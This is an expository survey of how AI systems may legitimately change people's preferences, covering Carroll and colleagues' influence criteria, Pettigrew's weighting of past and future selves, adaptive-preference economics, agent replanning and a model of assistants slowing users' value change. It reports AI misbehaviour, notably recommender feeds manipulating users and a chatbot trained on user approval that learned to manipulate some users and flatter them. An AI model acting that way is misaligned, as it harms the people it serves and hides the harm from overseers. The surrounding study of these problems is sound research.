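| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

The natural-shifts criterion grew out of earlier research on social media. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports that a Berkeley-led team found that some recommender systems shape users' preferences in potentially harmful ways. The team proposed choosing algorithms that keep those preferences closer to how they would develop naturally.

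This criterion can go wrong, as it does in the news feed example. If the reader had never been shown clickbait, they would still trust the feed, so the criterion scores every item as a trusting reader would, giving clickbait 8 and news 5. The system therefore keeps serving clickbait even though the actual reader has come to dislike it.

Removing a system's incentive to influence people does not stop it from influencing them. The forum post *counterfactual control incentives* describes a feed that could make a user so keen on pandas that they clicked every panda post. If the feed plans as though the user's opinions will stay the same, it shows cats instead. It then has no incentive to manipulate the user, but its posts can still change the user's opinions.

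### Is a more satisfied person better off?

A defender of the real-time criterion could accept the result for Bob. If his scores are accurate, he is ten times as satisfied after the conversion as before, and perhaps that makes up for one very bad step.

Carroll and colleagues reply with a case in which the criterion overrides a preference shared by a person's original and changed selves. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed self scores them at 25 and 20, so both prefer that the system do nothing. But when each step is scored by the self present at the time, three steps of inaction total 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by changing the person into someone who scores both actions higher.

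This could still be an improvement if the changed self were really happier, but the argument assumes that both selves use the same scale. Suppose conspiracist Bob reported scores of 5 and −5 instead of 100 and −100. He would still want the same policy, but three showings would now total −90 in real time, so the system would leave him alone. The agent in the food queue had a similar weakness, because its choice of weights depended on the units for fairness.

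Original Bob might try to protect himself by reporting an even lower score for conspiracy theories. But conspiracist Bob could respond by raising his own score, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. The initial, final and ParetoUD criteria do not add one self's scores to another's, although using the final criterion to choose which self to produce does require comparing them.

### Policies that every self accepts

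ParetoUD starts from a condition that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total under policy π when R_θ scores every step. Inaction always meets this condition, so the criterion adds that the system should not pass up an improvement that every self would accept.

The criterion permits some influence. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to do either. Whichever career Taylor took up, they would afterwards prefer to have chosen it. But the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that remaining undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The constrained real-time criterion would rule out encouraging either over any horizon longer than one step, because each career changes what Taylor wants.

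Philosophers have debated similar tests for nudges. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass that test. Richard Pettigrew replied that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. This protects Bob, but it also forbids nudging Diana, who objects when she is tired.

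Requiring agreement from every reachable self gives some unlikely selves a veto. Suppose a reading tutor could teach a child to love books or, by teaching badly, to hate them. The child who hates books is a reachable self and would rate even the good lessons as worse than no lessons. The good lessons therefore fail the test, although they would never produce that child. A more capable system could produce more kinds of people, so it might face more vetoes.

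Unanimity can also fail to rule out harm. In an example from the paper's appendix, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his target. If an AI system makes him anxious about dehydration, his target rises to three and he drinks two. His original self scores this as an improvement, from −1 to 0. His anxious self also prefers drinking two units to one, because two is closer to three.

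ParetoUD therefore allows the system to make Charlie anxious, even though his score as he lives each day falls from −1 to −5. He loses one of those five points for missing his target again and the other four for being anxious. But his anxious self subtracts those four points whichever policy the system follows, so they cancel out of the comparison. Charlie might well object to becoming a more anxious person, but none of his reward functions can represent that objection, because they score events and not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score such changes explicitly.

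### What counts as doing nothing?

The natural-shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD criteria all require describing what would happen if the AI system did nothing. This is simple enough for an AI personal trainer, which can stay silent. But a news feed has to show something, and researchers have compared feeds with chronological order, random recommendations, other recommender systems and no platform at all.

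In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. With the numbers above, the choice decides the result. If clickbait were the industry standard, the designer might take that as the baseline instead. A trusting reader scores three pieces of clickbait at 24 and three news stories at 15, so switching to news would make the reader's trusting self worse off, and ParetoUD would forbid it. The constrained real-time criterion would require the feed to disillusion its readers when the clickbait baseline would have.

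Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that people construct many of their preferences through interaction and that systems which structure interaction are never neutral. Even asking people what they want can change the answer. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the odds are the same. If Kanwal and Tran are right, designers may affect Bob's reward functions while measuring them.

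Some baselines are still better than others despite these objections. Staying silent is a reasonable baseline for an optional assistant, and a regulator could fix the baseline for news feeds in advance. But choosing a baseline requires judging which influences a person should accept, and the three criteria were supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

### How strong is the case against all eight?

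Carroll and colleagues conclude that each criterion either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that a criterion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The researchers chose scores that seemed plausible and did not collect them from anyone.

The evidence of excessive caution is weaker than the evidence of bad influence. In the paper's grading of five examples, the constrained real-time criterion always leads to acceptable or nearly acceptable behavior. The paper rates leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and marks nudging her as uncertain, because nudging could be paternalistic. The objection that this criterion is too cautious therefore depends on other cases, such as tutoring and therapy, in which people use a system because they want it to change them.

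The cases of Bob and Diana support a more general argument that does not depend on these eight criteria. Their problems are mathematically identical, so anyone who wants a system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs a rule based on more than scores and transitions.

A fuller description could include the missing facts, such as whether the system told the truth or whether the person had asked for encouragement in advance. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that deals with many kinds of situation. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't show that no acceptable rule exists. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people often manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change.

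### Evidence from chatbots and newer proposals

Current training methods resemble some of the eight criteria. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the real-time criterion, since users click according to what they want at that moment. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished replies come closer to the final criterion, because a reply can affect the judgment of the person who rates it. This may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

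*Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) reports an experiment on this kind of incentive. The researchers further trained a chatbot that had already undergone safety training, this time to get a thumbs-up from users. Its reward rose, but it also learned to manipulate some users, so rarely that a high average rating could easily hide it. One test case involved a user whose methamphetamine addiction appeared in the chatbot's memory.

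The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues that measures how satisfied each party is with a whole course of events rather than with each output separately. This suits requirements that extend over time, such as taking turns. But when one person's standard changes, someone still has to decide which version of that person must be satisfied.

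Kanwal and Tran would shift attention from satisfying people's preferences to governing how AI systems change them. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. They also want this development to leave people better able to act under uncertainty. They distinguish layers of preference, from passing wants, through practical goals and personal commitments, to lasting values.

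These layers suggest a way to distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana has a long-standing commitment to getting fit, the nudge overrides a passing want in favour of something she cares about more. Bob's original commitments don't support the conspiracy theories in this way. On the same basis, Alice's first request would take precedence if her second was only a craving, but not if she had reconsidered her priorities.

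Endorsement on reflection is harder to apply, because conspiracist Bob may reflect at length and still approve of his conversion. Requiring values to rest on good information gives a better reason to reject his judgment, which depends on false beliefs. This requirement doesn't settle Derek's case, because he can know exactly what a poet's life is like both before and after he begins one and still change his mind about whether to live it.

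## Can the verdicts of successive objectives be combined?

Most of the eight criteria choose one of a person's objectives as the standard, or apply each objective only to the time when the person holds it. Neither approach helps much with the reluctant poet, whose ambition lasts only until he fulfils it. Some philosophers and economists have instead tried to combine all of a person's objectives into one verdict, much as a committee combines its members' views.

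The poet example comes from Parfit's own life, which he discusses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not the desire lasted. He later lost the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew disagrees and offers a formula in which past, present and future objectives can all count.

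### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are that person's selves at different times. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = α₁U₁(o) + α₂U₂(o) + … + αₙUₙ(o),

where Uᵢ(o) is the utility that self i gives to the outcome and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. If the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the person averages V over the possible outcomes, using their present beliefs about how likely each one is. Past beliefs need no weight of their own, because present beliefs should already take account of the evidence behind them. Values are different, since a self whose values the group ignored would have a complaint.

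One of the book's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician, but has recently lost interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. In a milder version of her case, her selves might value the two careers like this:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the band | 10 | 4 | 0 |
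| Study physics | 0 | 6 | 8 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the band scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4.0 and physics scores 0 + 3 + 2.4 = 5.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the band scores 6.2 and physics 3.4. Under the second set of weights, Blandine joins the band even though her present and future selves would both rather study physics.

### Where do the weights come from?

Pettigrew finds few constraints on the weights, and thinks those few are closer to moral requirements than rational ones. The book mostly offers considerations a person might take into account.

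One reason to consider a past self's preferences is gratitude. Blandine's past self stayed at home to practise and study while her school friends went out, and without that work she would not have her university place. Pettigrew compares her with a young woman whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her, and who may reasonably take her grandmother's hopes into account when deciding whether to go to university. On this view, someone who has justly benefited from a past self's sacrifices is obliged to give that self's preferences some weight.

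The argument applies to fewer past selves than it seems to. Pettigrew counts an action as a sacrifice only if the person neither expected nor intended to be compensated for it, because otherwise people could create obligations by doing favours nobody asked for. Blandine's practice was therefore a sacrifice only if she did it to give her later self a free choice, and an investment if she did it to become a musician. So the past self who cared most about a musical career may have the weakest claim.

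The weights could also depend on how closely the selves are connected. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, suggested that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. His later work argued that shared memories, beliefs and character often matter more than simply being the same person. People usually share less with more distant selves, which could justify giving those selves less weight. Pettigrew thinks equal weights, though they might look neutral, would alienate people from their own decisions by making them act on the wishes of selves they hardly recognise.

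Selves can also be close or distant in their values. In an example from Parfit, a young socialist Russian count signs a document giving the land he will inherit to the peasants. He makes his wife promise not to cancel it, even if he later asks her to. Alice gave her AI assistant a similar instruction about fast food. Parfit thinks the wife should keep her promise when the count, now older and more conservative, asks her to break it. Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values, at least on the matters the decision affects.

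This also limits the influence of extreme selves. Suppose a man can commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that at retirement he will want the money for his children. With fixed weights, his later self would always prevail if he cared strongly enough. Under Pettigrew's suggestion, the later self gets less weight as his values move away from the man's present ones. But the weight has to fall fast enough to offset the stronger preference. If the later self came to care ten times as much and his weight only halved, his influence would still grow fivefold.

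Like judging everything by the initial objective, the suggestion protects whatever values the person already has, even those of conspiracist Bob.

### When the choice decides who will judge it

The same three selves judge both of Blandine's careers, but a choice often determines what the later self will value. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will then value police work at 10 and conservation at 1. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same.

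The formula scores each career by the selves who would exist if Aneri chose it. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α. Police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation scores 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7. The police officer's low opinion of conservation is not counted, because that officer would not exist if Aneri had chosen conservation.

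The formula can give an answer even when a person would regret either choice. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses such a case, in which someone is considering marriage. In Pettigrew's version, a woman could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise her standards above what the novel achieves. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Suppose she now values having written the novel at 6 and not having written it at 4, and that after writing it she would value the two at 3 and 5. If her present and later selves get equal weight, writing scores (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 and not writing scores (4 + 4)/2 = 4. She should therefore write the novel, although she will then wish she hadn't.

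Pettigrew also lets the weights vary with the choice. Aneri's values as a police officer would differ from her values today, so her police officer self might get a weight of only 0.2. Police work would then score 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, and Aneri should choose conservation.

When weights vary in this way, an option can score lower even though every self prefers it. Suppose a woman's present self values two jobs at 2 and 3, and her later self values them at 8 and 9 whichever job she takes. Both selves prefer the second job. The first job would keep her among old friends and memories, so she gives her later self a weight of 0.9 if she takes it and 0.1 if she doesn't. The first job then scores 0.2 + 7.2 = 7.4, and the second scores 2.7 + 0.9 = 3.6. She could avoid this by using the same weights for both jobs, but that rule would also stop Aneri from giving less weight to a self with more distant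 values.

### Are the selves using the same scale?

The weighted sum needs a common scale, as does the comparison of Bob's scores before and after his conversion. If we double every number that Blandine's past self gave, the first set of weights yields 6.0 for the band and 5.4 for physics, and the verdict changes.

Pettigrew measures how much a self values an outcome by finding an equally good gamble between that self's best and worst outcomes. The zero and unit of the resulting scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the self's own choices do not settle which scale to use.

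A simple remedy would be to score every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the score of a lemon ice cream by imagining a worse outcome than any he had considered. If the ice cream is halfway up his scale, it scores 0.5. If he then thinks of something so bad that it doubles the length of the scale, the ice cream scores 0.75.

Aneri might instead look for something whose value has not changed, such as the difference between eating chocolate and vanilla ice cream. This would give her present and later selves' utility scales a common unit but not a common zero, and the comparison of careers depends on the zero. With equal weights for the two selves, police work scores (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5. Subtracting 4 from all the police officer's utilities leaves the officer's preferences unchanged, but it lowers the score for police work to 4.5, below the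 5 for conservation.

Pettigrew proposes comparing the change in one outcome's value with the difference in value between two outcomes. Suppose Aneri's old self valued police work at 3 and a job as a park ranger at 10. After joining the police, she might judge that the value of police work has risen by the old gap between those two jobs, which puts it at 10 on her old scale. One more comparison of this kind, about the conservation job, fixes the rest of the new scale. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, since they only have to compare differences.

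It is more reasonable to assume that people can put themselves in the position of their past selves than of their future selves. Aneri has to choose whether to become a police officer before she has been one, and L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that people cannot put themselves in the position of some of their future selves. Paul calls an experience personally transformative when it changes our values, as Pettigrew explains in an article on nudges. Becoming a parent is a standard example. A childless person may be unable to tell whether losing their own job now would be worse than seeing their future child lose one.

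The formula can treat a person's future values as another uncertainty. If studies suggested that 70% of recruits come to value police work at 10 and the rest still value it at 3, Aneri could expect a later value of 7.9. With equal weights, police work would score 5.45 and still beat conservation. Paul worries that someone who decides this way relies on facts about other people instead of their own view of their future, and so does not choose authentically. A more practical problem is that a survey can measure how satisfied police officers are without showing how their satisfaction compares with Aneri's present scale.

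### Improvement by small steps

Someone who always gives most weight to their present self will change their weights as time passes, which can lose them money. In Pettigrew's example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning you pay a little to have *Hamilton* instead of *In the Heights*. In the afternoon you change your mind and pay a little more to switch to *In the Heights*, which you could have had for nothing. Pettigrew denies that being vulnerable to such losses makes a person irrational.

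The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has studied which kinds of preference change make such losses impossible. His method needs no weights. In von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, an improvement sequence is a chain of options in which each is better than the one before, according to the preferences of someone used to the one before. To see how such a chain can go wrong, suppose a tenant can live in flat A, B or C, and that the tenant's ranking depends on which flat they are used to:

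| Used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Moving costs £100, and the tenant always wants the better flat enough to pay. The tenant moves from A to B, then to C, then back to A. Each move was an improvement by the tenant's preferences at the time, but the tenant is back in A with £300 less.

Von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if they satisfy the following condition: whenever a person used to x prefers y, they also prefer y to x once they are used to y. This rules out circles of two steps, such as those of a person who always wants whatever they don't have. It does not rule out longer circles, because the tenant's preferences are adaptive. The proof that there are no circles therefore needs three more assumptions, and it concerns baskets of goods whose quantities can vary smoothly:

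- **Continuity.** If a person prefers one basket to another, they still do after a small enough change in either basket or in their preferences.
- **Non-satiation.** Whatever a person is used to, they prefer a basket with more of every good.
- **Regularity.** An indifference curve joins baskets that a person finds equally good. With two goods, if we draw the curves through one basket for two different sets of preferences, they either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more than two goods, this must hold for every two-dimensional slice of the space of baskets. In addition, if x, y and z form an improvement sequence, the person must also be able to improve from x to some mixture of x and z, and from there to z.

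Under these assumptions, if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence can return to its starting point or end at a basket with less of everything than the first. Returning from such a basket to the start would be another improvement, which would complete a circle. The theorem assumes that preferences adjust fully between steps. For preferences that adjust gradually, von Weizsäcker also requires them to be "smoothly adaptive". *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* summarizes von Weizsäcker (2014) as showing that there are no circles if and only if preferences are adaptive, but the tenant example shows that the other assumptions also matter.

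A special case has a much shorter proof. Suppose we can score baskets on a scale that all the selves share, and that each basket scores highest when the person is used to it. Moving to a better basket raises the score, and getting used to it raises the score further or leaves it the same. The score rises with every move, so the person can never return to the start. The general theorem is more useful because it does not need a shared scale.

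To compare the end of an improvement sequence with its start, von Weizsäcker assumes that there are no circles, so if a sequence leads from x to y, none leads back. He also assumes that, at constant prices and with a constant budget, a person eventually buys the same basket whatever preferences they began with. With continuity and non-satiation, these assumptions guarantee a fixed function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. In that definite sense y is better than x, but V doesn't measure how much better, or show whether the person at x would choose y directly.

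For example, suppose someone values y hours of piano a week at y − (y − x)², where x is the number of hours they are used to. If they never play, they would refuse to jump to three hours, because that scores 3 − 9 = −6 and staying at none scores 0. But they would accept half an hour, which scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Once they are used to that, they would accept another half hour, and after six such steps they would be playing three hours a week and would not want to give it up.

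The same arithmetic would apply to glasses of wine. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg uses alcohol and tobacco to challenge von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom, under which people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know it will change their preferences. Many people would refuse the first glass if they could see the whole sequence. A feed could convert Bob in the same way by showing him videos that are each only slightly more extreme than the last.

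Vanberg also warns that the function V could seem to justify coercion. If three hours of piano are truly better than none, a parent or government might force someone to make the jump they would refuse. Yet von Weizsäcker wants his theory to serve a free society, in which people's choices are legitimate simply because they are theirs. Vanberg replies that this view doesn't need a single correct ranking of outcomes. Von Weizsäcker's aim is unchanged in *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), which tries to judge economic policy by people's own preferences without assuming that those preferences are fixed.

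### Sour grapes

People may also want little because they have never been able to get more. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such people to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If they are content, it may be only because they have got used to a bad situation. Von Weizsäcker (2005) notes in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* that his use of "adaptive" is closely related to Elster's.

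The weighted sum can even recommend this kind of adaptation. Pettigrew considers someone who can either campaign against oppression or learn to accept it. Suppose their past and present selves value the existing society at 2, but a later self who had learned to accept it would value it at 10. Campaigning would bring a modest reform, which all three selves would value at 4. With equal weights, acceptance scores (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7, which is higher than the 4 for campaigning.

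Pettigrew finds such conclusions unpalatable and sometimes monstrous. Suppose the later self gets a weight of only 0.1 because its values are so distant, and the other two selves get 0.45 each. Acceptance then scores 2.8 and campaigning wins. But this helps only a person who still objects to the oppression. If someone accepted it long ago, the distant self, which now gets little weight, is the one who would want more. Pettigrew also considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, which would help here, but someone must then decide which values are impermissible.

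Improvement sequences handle some of these cases better. A person who loses an opportunity and then gets used to the loss has not followed an improvement sequence, because they did not prefer the loss when it happened. The theory also does not judge improvement only by what people currently say they want. Someone who has learned not to want an education might still agree to one evening class, enjoy it and sign up for more, and the theory would then count the education as an improvement.

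If they refuse even the first class, there may be no such path. People cannot stay stuck in this way if everyone with the same budget ends up buying the same things, whatever their initial preferences. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that without this assumption, a person is likely to settle for something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best they could have.

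## How fast should an objective follow a changing environment?

Von Weizsäcker's theorem assumes that a person's preferences adjust fully before each new choice, but circumstances usually change sooner. An agent that revises its objective too slowly may pursue something that no longer matters, while one that revises it at every opportunity may spend all its time deliberating or react to changes that soon reverse.

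### The cost of reconsidering

Kinny and Georgeff studied this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear, and an agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. The agent's final aim is always to score as many points as possible, so heading for a different hole changes only the means. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, and cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score available.

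Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly relative to the agent, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or that a better one had appeared.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, added an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. It keeps going as long as

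distance to its present hole < average distance to a square ÷ number of new holes,

where the number of new holes is its estimate of how many have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is ten squares and two holes have probably appeared, it keeps going only if its present hole is less than five squares away.

Each agent ran 25 times, for 15,000 steps, in worlds whose rate of change ranged from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent won at higher rates. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took up to four steps, the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made fewer moves. Planning time hurt the cautious agent most, because it stopped to plan before every move. However, the adaptive agent knew in advance how often holes would appear, which few real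 agents know.

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, in a version of Tileworld where agents also had to refuel and could stockpile tiles. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world, time spent deliberating is more valuable, but an agent that ignores new options also loses more, because it completes so few tasks that each one matters.

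### When a new plan costs almost nothing

A language model can write a new plan in seconds, which may favour the cautious strategy. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) compares patching a damaged plan with starting afresh. Suppose a new plan would be worth 3 points more than a patched one, but we deduct 5 points for making a new plan and only 1 for patching. The 4-point difference in deductions outweighs the 3-point gain, so the agent should patch. If the deduction for a new plan falls to 1, the agent should replan.

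But other people or agents may be relying on the old plan. If each changed action loses them half a point and the new plan changes ten more actions than the patch, the agent should patch after all. The paper predicts that as planning takes fewer resources, agents will revise their plans at nearly every disturbance unless their designers penalize changed actions. Too large a penalty causes the opposite problem, which the paper calls "stability lock-in", where the agent keeps patching however badly the plan is damaged.

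Replanning can have drawbacks, too. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that a robot's planning prompt gets longer as observations and failures accumulate, which makes replanning slower and less predictable late in a task. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) describes another drawback, instability, as when an agent keeps switching between subgoals and retracing its steps.

Experiments with language models support both frequent and infrequent replanning. In *PilotRL* (2025), a small model did best on simulated navigation tasks when it updated its plan at every step. Its success rate was 14.96% lower when it updated every five steps. This suggests that outdated plans can hurt performance, but the test compared only fixed schedules, so it doesn't show that every update was necessary.

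*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested a more selective rule, under which an agent replans only when its partner's behaviour contradicts its beliefs about the partner. In one setting, this agent replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps led to 43 replans and a reward of 1,490, while asking a separate language model when to replan led to 119 replans and a reward of 1,480. Some of the simpler rules earned more in other settings, but none did so consistently.

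A selective agent still has to spend effort deciding what deserves its attention. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* proposes that an agent should reconsider its intention when a conflicting option is valuable enough in at least one respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. Under this rule, a cyclist riding to a café would not compare it with every shop along the way, but would stop for someone lying injured by the road.

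### An assistant that holds its user back

In the Tileworld, the score defines success throughout. People's values can also fall behind their circumstances, and an AI assistant that learns from their past behaviour may make those values even slower to adapt. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this with three quantities. E stands for the values that best suit the user's environment, V for the user's actual values and M for the assistant's estimate of V. For example, each could be a number for how much weight to give job security over independence.

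Without random variation or social influence, the changes at each step are

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

change in M = λ(V − M).

The user learns from the environment at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture of the user at rate λ. The assistant also pulls the user towards that picture with strength α, for example by giving advice that fits the person the user used to be.

Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed v. Eventually all three quantities move at that speed, each a fixed distance behind the one it follows. The second equation then becomes v = λ(V − M), so the assistant's picture trails the user by v/λ. Putting this into the first equation gives v = w(E − V) − αv/λ, and therefore

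lag = E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w.

This agrees with the paper's formula. With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, it gives:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Updating rate (λ) | User's lag behind the environment | Assistant's lag behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The pull triples the user's lag when the assistant updates slowly, but increases it by less than half when the assistant updates quickly. Even if the assistant's picture were perfectly current, the user would still lag by v/w, because the user also takes time to learn.

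The first two rows show why users might not notice the harm. The assistant's picture of the user is equally accurate in both, and in the model people use an assistant more when it understands them well. At the paper's default setting, they would use it about 95% of the time in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even the gap that does exist between its picture and the user.

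They also prove that under constant drift, increasing α always increases the total error. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the assistant in the basic model can only pull its user towards the past. It never raises w by telling the user something new about the environment. An assistant could also lower w, as in an extension of the model where part of what the user takes to be the environment is the assistant's picture of the user. If that part is one half, the lag of 0.30 in the table becomes 0.70.

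The environment may also respond to people, as when institutions adapt to public opinion. If users are slow to change, the institutions slow down too. Suppose institutions move towards the average user at a rate of 0.05. With the numbers above, the environment would advance at 67% of its outside pace if assistants exerted no pull, and at 40% with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1.

### How long does lock-in last?

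The paper's simulations add random exploration and social influence. The standard version runs for 10,000 steps with 1,000 users, who each have an assistant and hold values on 60 dimensions. Users whose assistants pulled more strongly ended up with lower utility. When the best values suddenly jumped by 0.8, these users also took longer to regain 90% of their former utility. Recovery was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1.

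In a more extreme test, the best values jumped by 1.5 after 30 steps of a 150-step run. Users recovered quickly with α = 0.1, but with α = 0.5 they remained far from the new values and kept relying heavily on their assistants.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this as lock-in, but the run ended only 120 steps after the jump. They prove in an appendix that disturbances in their basic model always die away. With the default rates (w = 0.05, λ = 0.1) and no social influence, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps with no pull, every 32 steps with α = 0.1, and every 89 steps with α = 0.5. The basic model therefore predicts a long delay rather than a permanent trap, though a long enough delay could do as much damage if the environment kept changing.

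Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user falls behind. In a simulation, this freed users whom a constant pull of 0.8 would have held back. But the assistant's picture stayed near the old values, and it dragged users back once the pull recovered. Raising λ at the same time prevented this. Both adjustments depend on the distance between V and E, so the assistant would need to know which values best suit the environment. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals.

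### Is the environment always right?

The model defines E as the best values to have, so lagging behind it is always a loss. This is reasonable when E stands for something like the skills a changing economy rewards, but social pressure can also push people towards worse values. If a society is gradually abandoning its protections for human rights, someone who lags behind may be morally better off, even if they suffer for it. Tomašev and colleagues mention this case and say that their model cannot distinguish harmful drift from useful adaptation.

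A slow response also offers some protection against temporary changes. Suppose a panic shifts E by 1 for ten steps. With w = 0.1, a user without an assistant moves 65% of the way towards the panic's values by the time it ends. Adding an assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 reduces this to 40%. The assistant's pull also delays worthwhile changes, because the equations don't distinguish them from a panic while they are happening.

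A designer who wants users to keep up therefore has to judge which changes in the environment the objective should follow. The speed of a change isn't enough to decide this, because a panic and a real emergency may both begin overnight.

### Telling change from noise

The assistant in these equations observes the user's values exactly, so a higher λ always helps. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating might cause oscillations in practice. A real assistant also has to infer values from choices, which vary with mood and attention, so a high λ can make it follow those variations even when the user's values haven't changed.

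Suppose the assistant does not influence the user's values, which move by 0.01 per step, and each observation of them contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way toward each new observation, the estimate lags by 0.01/λ on average, and the random errors make it fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(λ/(2 − λ)). The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the lag and this standard deviation.

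| Updating rate (λ) | Error from lag | Error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best rate is about 0.16. If the user's values moved a tenth as fast, it would be about 0.035, because the assistant could average over more observations. The best rate depends on how fast the user's values change compared with how noisy the evidence is, and an assistant has to estimate both from the same choices.

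Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much moral judgments vary over a period of up to two weeks. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and the time already spent waiting. Each of the five sessions contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled to make them hard to recognise. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

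When asked the same question repeatedly, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. Their answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced or when participants took more features into account.

This measure does not depend on the order of the answers. Someone who chose patient A in the first five presentations and patient B in the next five would get the same score as someone who alternated between them. The first pattern looks like a change of mind and the second like indecision.

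Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and checked how often that person's models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split the participants at the median twice, by how steady their answers were and by how steady their models were. On this split, 147 people were steady in both, 153 were unsteady in both, and 104 were unsteady in only one.

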